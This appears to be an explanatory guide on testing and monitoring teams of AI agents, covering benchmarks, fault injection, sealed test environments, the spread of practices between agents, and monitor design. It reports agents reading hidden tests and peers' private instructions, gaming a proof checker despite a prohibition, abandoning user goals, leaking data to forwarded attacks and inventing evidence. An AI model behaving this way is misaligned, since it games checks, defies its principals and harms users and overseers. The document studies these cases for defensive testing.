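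An episode's outcome doesn't fully measure how safe it was. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this before the agents reached a truce. The 98% therefore doesn't mean that 98% of episodes were peaceful.

Agents can also fail a user by agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language made the program run best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one case, an agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A tester should also record the most forceful action in each episode and whether the agents consulted a person before giving up a user's goal.

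### A scarce shared resource

Agents can interfere with each other even when their goals don't conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Frequent retries may work well for an agent that has the system to itself, but they cause trouble when many agents choose them. Agents are likely to make the same choice when they use the same model and have similar contexts. Anthropic saw this similarity in harmless settings too. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared code project exactly the same name. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

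An average from single-agent tests can mislead about how often a team will fail. Suppose each agent retries aggressively 10% of the time, and the system fails only if all ten agents in a team do so at once. The system would fail in one run in ten billion if the agents chose independently, but in one run in ten if they always made the same choice. Tests of separate agents would give the same 10% average in both cases.

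Testers can check for this by running the same task with identical agents and then with agents that have different models or starting contexts, and comparing the number of requests per accepted job. Anthropic suggests that a central forum for agreeing on rules might help, depending on the agents' prompts and how readily the model cooperates. A third condition with such a forum would test whether it does. The 117 jobs come from a single run, so they show how bad the result can be but not how often it happens.

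### Reaching agreement

Computer scientists have studied for decades how separate machines can agree by exchanging messages. The standard problems from this research make useful tests of agent teams, because a program can check the answer and the tester can choose the team's size.

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from five of these problems. Each agent can message only its neighbours in a network, and in each round all agents send their messages at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives its answer.

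- **Consensus:** all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
- **Matching:** agents pair up with neighbours until no further pair is possible.
- **Colouring:** each agent joins one of a limited number of groups, and no two neighbours join the same one.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents select coordinators so that every link has one at one end or both, with none to spare.

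A run passes only if the whole network's answer is correct. Consensus and leader election run for 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the largest number of links separating any two agents, so information has time to cross the network and come back. The table gives results for three of the ten models on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Matching | Colouring | Vertex cover |
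|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 55% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 12% | 5% | 22% |

These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap enough to run in larger networks, solved almost nothing with 100 agents. In the transcripts, some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the network, but they also pointed out conflicts between other agents' answers and helped resolve them.

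The consensus scores may be high partly because the agents were similar. If every copy of a model prefers 0, a team can agree without communicating, but the same preference makes colouring harder because neighbours must choose different colours. Running the task with all channels closed would show how much the messages contribute.

Agents did worse in more recent tests of a harder form of consensus. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent received a random starting number between 0 and 50. In each round, the agents broadcast a proposed number with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus was valid only if all honest agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

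Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a faulty agent reached a valid consensus. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate was 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B's rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but 59.1% when it warned that they might be present, although none were.

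Most failures were timeouts, not agreements on an invalid number. Engineers call this a loss of liveness, meaning the system stops making progress. A test that checks only for wrong answers would miss these failures, so every agreement test needs a time limit and a separate count of runs that reach it. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, the success rate fell further, and the usual result was again no agreement.

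According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), these failures don't come from the difficulty of the problem. Classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm can reach agreement among *N* agents, *B* of them malicious, if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1. Eight honest agents and one malicious one are well within this limit, but agents that followed only a prompt could still fail to agree. Agreement returned in networks where every agent could reach every other when ordinary code filtered the values the agents received, as classical algorithms do. Both papers tested small or simple settings, and Berdoz and colleagues used only two models from one family, so the percentages may not hold for stronger models.

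### Faults in the messages

All these tests assume that messages arrive as their senders wrote them, but a runtime may lose a message or deliver it late. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults in agent teams, points out that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for a tester to wait for. The tester can instead cause a fault on purpose and observe the effects, a method called fault injection. Engineers have long tested ordinary distributed software this way.

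In a peer-to-peer team, the runtime can inject a fault after it has stored a message and before the recipient reads it, without any change to the agents. The tester needs to decide in advance what counts as a pass. For the invoice team, the criteria might be these:

| Fault | What the runtime does | The team passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Confirms the tax agent's note on rounding but never delivers it | The formatting agent asks about rounding or reports that it doesn't know the rule |
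| Delay | Delivers the note after the formatting agent has finished | The formatting agent corrects its work, or the team reports that the invoice may be wrong |
| Duplicate | Delivers a request to send the invoice twice | The customer receives one invoice |
| Reorder | Delivers a correction before the message it corrects | The invoice uses the corrected figure |
| Corrupt | Changes the tax rate or cuts the message short | An agent notices the problem before the invoice goes out |

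The criteria cover the agents' actions as well as the final invoice, because a team that guesses the rounding rule will sometimes get the invoice right by luck.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar list of expected behaviours. For example, an agent that receives a malformed message should check it and return an error. But when an agent times out or crashes, the orchestrator (coordinator) in the guide should try again or reassign the work. A peer-to-peer team has no orchestrator, so the tester must decide which agent should react. A reasonable rule is that any agent waiting for a reply must report if none arrives within a set number of turns.

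Corruption is much harder to detect when the message's format is still valid. If a tax rate of 18% becomes 8%, an agent can find the error only by comparing the figure with another source. Agents in Grötschla and colleagues' benchmark readily accepted false statements, which suggests that agents will often miss such errors. Anthropic's lying scout is a version of the same test, in which one sender corrupts its own reports at a set rate.

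To measure the effect of a fault, the tester should start runs with and without it from the same restored state, as when testing the removal of a message. The runtime must also log whether the fault occurred. If the tester plans to drop the note on rounding in 20 runs but the tax agent sends it in only 12, the fault can't occur in the other eight, so those runs can't be used to measure its effect. *When Messages Go Wrong* also compares matched runs, and examines whether the stage at which a fault occurs matters and how often failures are silent. A lost note on rounding could easily cause a silent failure, since the program would still run and the invoice would look normal.

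*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports the effect of delaying either one model call or one message between agents by one second, in a small planner-and-coder system and in ChatDev, a simulated software company. It measures the effect as amplification, the slowdown of the whole run relative to the delay.

| System | Delayed model call | Delayed message |
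|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | Mean 1.053 | Mean 1.295, median 1.390 |
| ChatDev | Mean 48.1, median 13.9 | Mean 59.2, median 6.6 |

In ChatDev, delaying the message looks worse by the mean, but delaying the model call looks worse by the median, probably because a few very slow runs dominate the means. It is also doubtful that a one-second delay caused an extra minute of work, because ChatDev's agents write new text in every run, and two runs without any delay might differ by as much. Comparing undelayed runs with each other would show how much of the amplification is ordinary variation.

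Both systems pass work along a planned sequence, where a late message mainly delays the work. Peers that don't wait for each other may make a decision or use up their budget before the message arrives, so a test of delays should measure the quality of the result as well as the running time.

### Keeping the test sealed

These results mean little if agents can read material that was meant to be hidden from them. In Destefanis and Aste's main collection, agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs, the reference solution in 77 and another agent's private instructions in 129. Seeing the tests or the solution can raise the success rate. An agent that has read a peer's instructions no longer needs the peer to tell it anything, so the run doesn't test split knowledge or ownership.

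The researchers used a sealed environment for their 244 later runs with decoy files. They moved each team's working folder away from the sensitive files and put the decoys where the hidden tests and the other agents' instructions had been. The decoys had the original names but contained only a marked placeholder. They also left a copy of the run's manifest, a file describing the set-up, that omitted the locations of the grading files. They logged every read the agents made through the runtime's file tools.

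| File | Share of sealed runs in which an agent opened it |
|---|---|
| Decoy for the hidden tests | 80% |
| Decoy for another agent's instructions | 66% |
| Run manifest | 61% |

No prompt told the agents to look for these files, but none forbade it, and in the main collection the agents openly reported what they had found. The figures are therefore little evidence that the agents intended to deceive, but they strongly suggest that a tester can't rely on agents to leave nearby files alone.

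Teams of eight with contradictory rules, no coordinator and no shared files for coordination passed all 20 of their runs in the main collection, but only about two thirds in the sealed environment. Access to the hidden tests probably accounts for much of the difference, since agents in the main collection read them most often when teams of eight had contradictory rules.

No logged read got past the seal to a real file, but the log didn't cover reads through shell commands, and the real files stayed on the same machine during each run. It is safer to run the agents under accounts or on machines without access to the grading files, and to copy the finished work elsewhere for grading. The operating system should log every attempted read, including those from the shell, so that the tester can still see what the agents looked for. An agent that opens an obvious placeholder may also realise that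 it is in a test, so its later behaviour may differ from what it would do in real use.

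## How behaviour spreads from agent to agent

Agents read what their peers write and often copy it, so one agent's habit can spread to the whole team. A tester who injects a fault at a chosen point therefore can't control how far it spreads.

Suppose the tax agent in an invoice team finds that it finishes sooner if it skips the last check of the totals. It recommends this in the team's shared notes. The formatting agent reads the note, skips its own last check and passes the tip to a third agent. Nobody has attacked the team, and the agents may never discuss whether skipping the check is a good idea. The practice keeps spreading as long as agents that adopt it also describe it where others will read it.

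### A simple model of spread

The simplest model comes from the study of epidemics. It uses one number, R, the average number of agents that pick up a practice from each agent that already has it:

R = peers reached × probability that each adopts the practice.

If every adopter tells six peers and each of them adopts the practice with probability 0.2, R is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Each round of adopters is on average 20% larger than the one before, so the practice can grow. With four peers, R is 0.8 and the rounds shrink. One original case then leads to an expected total of

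1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

cases, including the first.

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee growth. With six peers, there is a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none of them adopts the practice, and it can also die out later. In a large population, the probability *q* that it eventually dies out satisfies

*q* = (0.8 + 0.2*q*)⁶,

because each of the six peers either ignores the practice or adopts it and starts a line that dies out. The solution is about 63%. A tester who introduced such a practice five times, in separate runs, would have a 10% chance of seeing it disappear every time.

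A tip that is too unconvincing to spread by direct message can still spread by broadcast, because a broadcast reaches so many agents. Suppose an agent in a team of 100 broadcasts a tip to its 99 peers, and each adopts it with a probability of only 0.02. The expected number of adopters is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. If the agent told only six peers, the expected number would be 0.12. Destefanis and Aste's agents used broadcasts more as their teams grew. A tip's spread has to slow eventually, since every broadcast goes to the same team and fewer agents remain to be persuaded.

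### Where the model fails

The model assumes that an adopter reaches a fixed number of peers and then stops, but a shared file keeps reaching new readers after its author has finished. If two new agents an hour read a file for fifteen days, it has 720 readers, and even an adoption probability of 0.02 gives about 14 adopters.

The model also assumes that each agent chooses independently. But agents that run on the same AI model may all adopt a tip or all ignore it, as with aggressive retries. A team with a low average adoption rate can therefore look safe in most tests and occasionally fail completely.

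Similar agents can start to behave alike without exchanging messages. Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from cases where something in a shared environment, such as a common code base, affects many agents in the same way. Researchers can tell the two apart by doing a second set of runs with the communication channels closed, but not by just counting how many agents adopt a behaviour.

Agents also receive the same tip more than once. If each message had an independent 2% chance of persuading an agent, about half of the agents would adopt the practice after 35 messages. Real agents may become easier to persuade with each repetition, or those that ignore the first message may ignore later ones for the same reason.

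Finally, some agents argue against a bad practice or correct a false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread through agent teams, includes this in its model. A false claim grows at first if

β × λ > δ,

where β describes how readily agents pass the claim to a neighbour, δ how readily they correct it, and λ depends on which agents can message each other. (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections.) For eight agents, λ is 7 in a full mesh and about 2.6 in a star. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the claim grows in the mesh, where β × λ is 0.7, and fades in the star, where it is 0.26.

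In the study's experiments, a single false statement could become the consensus of a whole team. Plainly stated falsehoods rarely spread far, but those that looked like part of an agent's normal work spread much more. Late corrections were less effective because the agents' contexts already contained many repetitions of the error.

### Copying on a public wiki

The most detailed measurements of copying outside a laboratory come from an accident in May and June 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, but they used the pages to share questions and answers. The agents remembered nothing from one run to the next, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the pages. A typical username was active for two hours, while the pages stayed up for a median of about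 fifteen days before the moderator deleted them.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the complete record, including what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Focusing on the 1,201 usernames that had edited pages about the test questions, they found that agents chose an option roughly as often as it appeared in front of them. For example, a page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the choices among existing pages. A page's visibility at that moment mattered much more than how many agents had already written on it.

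The agents also copied each other's usernames and wording. Only 6% of the words in their usernames had not appeared in an earlier username. When the page and the wiki's recent edits favoured different ways of writing something, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the choice between two competing forms, A and B, with the formula

P(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*,

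where *s* is the share of A among the uses an agent can see, *a* is the chance that it writes A even if it sees only B, and *b* is the chance that it writes B even if it sees only A. The sum *a* + *b* therefore measures how much the agents' own habits matter. It averaged 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters.

The formula implies a large advantage for the agent that writes first. Suppose *a* and *b* are equal, so that neither form is favoured, and the first agent on an empty page uses A. On average, A will account for about 84% of the first hundred uses if it is an invented term, and 65% if it is a typographic habit. New terms and procedures are therefore easier to establish than changes to the model's existing habits.

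A committed minority, meaning a few agents that always use the same form, can also shift a convention. If one writer in ten always uses A, the formula gives A a long-run share of about 78% for invented terms and 64% for habits, instead of 50%. The shift is gradual, with no tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues cite experiments on people in which a committed minority did tip a convention that the group was still settling. They also cite laboratory work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) as evidence that groups of language models develop shared conventions that no single agent holds.

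The wiki study can't prove that every match was a copy. The logs don't record what the agents read, and agents with the same task at the same time might independently choose the same page or a similar name. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the invented terms, which agents rarely produced unless they could see them.

Copying is useful when agents copy what works, but they don't always do so. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) had language-model agents search for high-reward locations alongside other agents. The language-model agents copied more than human participants did, but the correlation between how often an agent copied and how much reward it collected was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two simple search algorithms.

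### One hundred agents and a forbidden shortcut

Copying can also spread a practice that the agents have been told not to use. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*; The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*).

The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. The system added a proof to the library whenever an automatic checker accepted it. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass the checker would be detected and earn no credit.

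In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one of them found a way to make the checker accept false proofs, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The shortcut spread mainly through the library. Agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs there, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Some later passed it on in messages.

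| Response to the shortcut | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used it despite the rule | 9% |
| Held back at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

The library was open to all 100 agents, but only 38 learned of the shortcut, so the number of agents that can read a channel may greatly overstate how many it reaches. Of those 38, 14 (37%) used the shortcut. The share might have risen in a longer run, but the agents ran out of problems to solve after 27 minutes. Those 14 agents spoiled almost half of the group's results, so a tester should measure the damage as well as the number of adopters.

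The agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs succeed. One concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff, because its peers had cheated without being penalised. A problem also closed as soon as any agent had an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a peer that had cheated. Each success therefore gave the remaining agents evidence that cheating worked and a reason to do it. The simple model leaves out this effect because it uses a fixed probability.

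The objectors warned their peers in private and in public, reported the flaw, proposed fixes (as did some of the agents that cheated) and in some cases stopped work in protest. Their objections did not stop the cheating. Nobody read the feedback channel during the run, and the agents could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. The objections left a record that the researchers could read afterwards, and DeepMind argues on this basis for open, monitored channels.

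This is a single case, with one model, one kind of task and an unusually strong reward for speed. The 27 minutes and the percentages describe one run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but doesn't say how many there were or how quickly the shortcut spread in them.

### Tests on a live network

The DeepMind agents found their shortcut on their own, whereas Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, woke every few minutes and had built up weeks of conversation history. They could use a public forum, direct messages and a marketplace, but the platform limited how often they could post and use tools.

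In the spread test, an attacker sent one message to one agent in a group of six. All six complied, each giving away private data and forwarding the message to another agent of its choice. After six steps the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for.

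Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so R was exactly 1. The number of new cases didn't grow, but because every agent complied, only the limits could end the chain. The fact that all six agents complied doesn't show that agents always comply, or that the message would have reached the rest of the platform. Even if the six were independent trials, the result would be consistent with a true compliance rate as low as 61% at the 95% level.

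Another attack reached more agents. The attacker got one agent to post a false accusation about another on the forum and prompted a few others to support it. 42 agents wrote 299 comments, including 108 by the agent that made the post. Some agents invented further evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. As on the wiki, activity made the post more visible, which attracted more activity.

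Microsoft Research also showed that repetition can mislead an agent that tries to be careful. One attacker controlled three accounts, each of which told the target to check its request with the other two. Many agents did so and then complied, treating three messages from one source as independent evidence.

Protective behaviour also spread through the same forum as the false accusation. A few agents began warning others about suspicious requests without being instructed to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research doesn't report refusal rates before and after the post, so the size of the effect is unknown. There was also no comparison group, so some agents may have refused because they had seen the earlier attacks themselves.

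### What agents pass on

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed the same mix of harmful and protective behaviour on a smaller scale in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to edit their own instructions.

In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to keep a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added harmful instructions. At first the agent refused to follow them about half the time, but it always complied after the researcher reworded them. It also sent the document's link to a second agent without being told to. Links are hard to screen because someone can add harmful instructions to the document after the agent shares it.

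Agents don't always copy a practice exactly. When one agent taught another to download research papers, its first instructions failed because the second agent's machine was set up differently, so the two worked out another method together. Adapting a practice in this way makes useful skills easier to transfer, but a monitor that searches for the original wording of a harmful practice may miss the adapted version.

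Caution spread in a similar way. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other agreed. When the agents discussed the requests in a shared channel, the one that had refused warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and the other promised not to comply again. However, Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in that agent's memory files, so it may have lasted only as long as the conversation.

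Agents can also refuse to pass something on. One agent was asked to publish a broadcast with hidden instructions for other agents. It decoded the instructions, recognised them as an attack and declined. In a later test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, and the agent sent a false accusation to everyone on its mailing list.

These case studies show that each behaviour is possible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure how often it occurs. People started most of the agents' actions, and the set-up didn't follow the software's security recommendations.

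### How hard the spread is to stop

Anderson reports a more reassuring result from Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas and behaviours spread between agents and found the risks easy to mitigate for now. Anderson suggests that they might have found this partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would actually arise and spread in a large group.

That finding is compatible with Microsoft Research's, because an attack can spread easily through an unprepared network and still be easy to stop once someone adds a defence. The DeepMind run is a harder case. Training agents to distrust instructions from their peers would probably have helped against the message that reached all six of Microsoft's agents, but less against the shortcut, which agents learned from accepted proofs in a library they were supposed to use. The shortcut also helped agents get credit,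 while forwarding the attacker's message gained them nothing.

In *From Spark to Fire*, detecting a false claim did not reliably contain it unless the system also undid its effects or isolated the affected agents. In the DeepMind case, the 24 objecting agents had detected the cheating, but agents continued to learn the method from the false proofs because these stayed in the library.

Even removing the material may not be enough if the agents still have the same reason to use it. During the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cleared the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was. According to Anderson, the agents eventually set it up again. He also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on behaviour that spreads through subliminal associations in text. These associations would be much harder to filter.

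A tester can estimate R for a particular team with a harmless practice that agents are unlikely to invent, such as adding an unusual word to file names. The tester gives it to one agent and counts how many others adopt it directly from that agent, then repeats the run with the channels closed to see how many adopt it anyway. The tester should introduce the practice many times, because even a practice that can spread widely will often die out early. A harmless practice that saves the agents work is also worth testing, because agents have little reason to copy an unusual file name.

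## Monitoring a team while it runs

A harmless test practice can show how fast habits spread through a team. Once the team is doing real work, a monitor (a person or a program) has to notice when something harmful is spreading, using only what the runtime recorded.

### What to log

To reconstruct an exchange, an investigator needs seven facts about each message.

| Field | Example from the invoice team |
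|---|---|
| Sender | Tax agent |
| Recipient | Formatting agent |
| Content | The tax figure will be unrounded |
| Time sent | 10:02 |
| Time read | 10:09 |
| Message it answers | The formatting agent's question at 9:58 |
| Action that followed | The formatting agent changed its rounding code at 10:10 |

For a broadcast, the log needs a separate reading time for each recipient. For a shared file, it needs an entry for every version and every read, including reads through shell commands, which Destefanis and Aste's logs missed. The runtime should also number all events in one sequence, because the clocks on two machines can disagree about which event came first. The last field shows only what happened next, and the note may not be why the formatting agent changed its code. Finding out would take a counterfactual replay.

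Wang (2026), in *Agent Team Work Zone*, points out that Claude Code doesn't keep messages between teammates after a session and deletes session transcripts after thirty days by default. Anyone who may need to investigate later has to copy the messages while the team is running. Wang's system has agents save their messages and working notes as files in the project folder, which leaves a readable history. But the agents decide what goes into their notes, so the runtime still needs to keep its own log. It should store that log where the agents can't access it, because Destefanis and Aste's agents read their team's message log without being told to.

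### Rules over the trace

The simplest kind of monitor checks the trace against fixed rules. Suppose a coding team must not deploy a program (put it into use) before a second agent approves it. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A first attempt might be

¬deploy **W** approve.

Here ¬ means "not" and **W** means "until, if ever". No deployment may happen before an approval, and if no approval ever comes, no deployment may happen at all.

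This is too weak for a team that deploys often, because a single approval on Monday would satisfy it for the rest of the week. It also allows an agent to approve its own work. A better rule is

**G** ( deploy(*a*, *v*) → for some agent *b* ≠ *a*, **O** approve(*b*, *v*) ),

where **G** means "always" and **O** means "at some earlier time". Whenever agent *a* deploys version *v*, a different agent must already have approved that same version. A program can check this as follows:

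1. The runtime reports each approval and deployment to the monitor, with the agent's name and the version of the code.
2. The monitor keeps a list of approvals.
3. When a deployment arrives, the monitor searches the list for an approval of the same version by another agent.
4. If there is none, it raises an alert and attaches the relevant events.

The monitor can detect a breach of this rule as soon as it happens. A rule that every question must eventually get an answer is harder to check, because an answer could still arrive no matter how long the question has waited. Adding a deadline, such as ten turns, lets the monitor report a breach during the run.

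If the log is complete, a correctly programmed rule monitor catches every breach of its rules and raises no false alarms. But it can find only the problems that someone wrote a rule for. For example, a rule that requires approval is satisfied even if the approving agent never opened the code, unless another rule requires the approver to read the current version first.

### Comparing the message network with earlier runs

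Some failures break no rule but change who talks to whom, or how much. A statistical monitor looks for such changes:

1. It calculates measures such as the number of messages, partners and broadcasts for earlier runs of the same configuration.
2. It calculates the same measures for the current run at a comparable point, for example after 100 model calls.
3. It raises an alert if a value falls outside the range of the earlier runs.

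If a monitor flags any new run that sends more messages than any of 99 earlier runs, it has at most a 1% chance of flagging a normal run. If it uses ten such measures, the chance of a false alarm on a normal run can be up to 10%.

These figures assume that the old and new runs come from the same distribution, which may not be true, since Destefanis and Aste's two collections differed. A monitor based only on a quiet collection would probably flag most runs in a much busier one, so the earlier runs should come from many days. Even then, an unusual network is only a reason to look more closely, because network measures explained little of the variation in these teams' success.

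### A model that reads the messages

Suppose an agent advises its peers to skip the last check of the totals. This might break no rule about the order of events and would add very little traffic, but a language model that reads the messages could notice it:

1. The runtime gives the monitoring model a message together with the preceding exchange, both agents' tasks and the action that followed.
2. The prompt asks a specific question, such as whether the sender is encouraging the recipient to skip a required check.
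3. The model returns a score.
4. The software raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but causes more false alarms.

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate system, AgentXposed, on teams with a planted saboteur. The saboteur ran on the same model as its teammates but had hidden instructions to make the team's work worse or slower while appearing to cooperate. The teams worked on six sets of tasks, including arithmetic, programming and general knowledge, in centralised, layered and peer-to-peer arrangements. AgentXposed gave the agents increasingly probing questionnaires, based on the HEXACO personality model and the Reid interrogation technique. It also tracked how the agents influenced each other. Xie and colleagues report high accuracy against all six kinds of saboteur they tested, and better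 results with HEXACO than with two other personality models.

This is encouraging for teams that might contain a saboteur, but many team failures don't involve one. The invoice agents that disagreed about rounding had no hidden intentions for a questionnaire to reveal. An operator also needs separate figures for how often the monitor detects harmful messages and how often it flags harmless ones in the team's ordinary traffic. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate if one agent in five is a saboteur.

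### Five harmful messages in 50,000

Even a monitor with good figures can produce mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a company's agents send 50,000 messages a day, of which five are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 hits and 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false alarms.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alert, a person would need about 17 hours to review one day's alerts.

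| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 49% |

Perfect detection would add only one more hit every four days, so reducing false alarms is much more useful. However, showing that the false-alarm rate is low takes a lot of data. By the same formula as for clean runs, a tester would need about 30,000 independent harmless messages with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

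A second monitor can help by checking the first one's alerts. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 4.3 real alerts and 25 false ones remain each day, so about one in seven is real. This assumes the two monitors make different mistakes, but two copies of the same model with the same prompt would probably make many of the same ones.

### Patterns spread over several agents

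A monitor that sees only one agent can miss a problem even if it judges that agent correctly. In a Microsoft Research test, a message spread through six agents, each of which passed it to one other. A monitor watching a single agent might have noticed the leak of private data, but only someone who connected the six messages could see that they formed a circle.

Small changes can also become clear only when a monitor combines them. Suppose each of sixteen agents usually sends 100 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, and one hour they all send 120. Each agent is only one standard deviation above normal, which would happen by chance about 16% of the time. But if the agents vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is

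20 / √16 = 5,

so the team as a whole is four standard deviations above normal. That would almost never happen by chance.

Agents running on the same model probably don't vary independently. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the sixteen agents provide about as much information as three independent ones, and the team is only 1.7 standard deviations above normal. A team-wide monitor needs earlier data on the whole team to estimate how much the agents usually vary together.

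Some patterns may not exist in any individual agent. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of language models developed a collective bias that their members didn't have alone. Changing the size of the group could also strengthen, create or reverse a bias. Baronchelli calls this a blind spot in safety work that focuses on single models (City St George's, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*).

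Xie and colleagues also note that ordinary language-model moderators often miss harmful behaviour spread across several agents. They mention graph-based methods such as G-Safeguard, which use a neural network to check the whole conversation for abnormal patterns of influence. But a team-wide monitor needs access to everyone's messages, which may be a privacy problem when the agents work for different people.

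### Detecting a practice before it spreads

An alert does little good once the practice has reached most of the team. In the DeepMind experiment, the agents "solved" 34 problems with a forbidden shortcut in 27 minutes, about one every 48 seconds. At that average rate, a response after ten minutes would have come too late for about thirteen of them.

A statistical monitor could have tracked how quickly the system accepted proofs. Before the shortcut, the system accepted 37 in 57 minutes. The monitor could have calculated the probability of seeing at least as many proofs as the shortcut produced if they had kept arriving at random at that rate.

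| Time watched | Expected without the shortcut | Average with the shortcut | Chance of a false alarm at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.2 | About 6 | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 6.5 | About 13 | 1.6% |

Waiting five more minutes makes false alarms much rarer but allows six or seven more false proofs. The real rates probably weren't constant, because honest agents may solve the easiest problems first and a shortcut takes time to spread. If the number of agents using a practice doubles every five minutes, a ten-minute delay leaves four times as many agents to deal with.

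A rule or program can respond within seconds, but human review takes longer. In the earlier example, the monitor raised about 505 alerts a day. One reviewer could clear only 240 of them in an eight-hour shift, so a real alert might wait until the next day.

### When people can't understand the messages

Access to all of a team's messages doesn't help if no one can understand them. The New York company Emergence studied this problem in Emergence World 2, an experiment in a simulated town where agents live and work together for days or weeks. It published the results in September 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and an earlier experiment with five worlds.

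Emergence World 2 had eight worlds, each starting with ten agents. Seven used a single model each, and the eighth mixed them. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) adds that the worlds had a central bank and a reputation system. Most worlds ran for 16 days, but the Grok world died out on day four.

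Without being told to, the agents developed their own expressions and copied them from each other. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean a verified absence of a signal, which the agents treated as evidence. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the agent probably meant that three reviews had made the paper more accurate.

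The table shows the share of messages whose meaning was unclear. La Nación gives the peaks from the first days. The lower figures come from The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* and are probably averages over the whole run.

| World | Early peak | The Insider's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | About 55% | 40% |
| GPT | About 50% | 35% |
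| Claude | Over 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | About 20% | |
| Qwen and Mistral | Mostly under 5% | |

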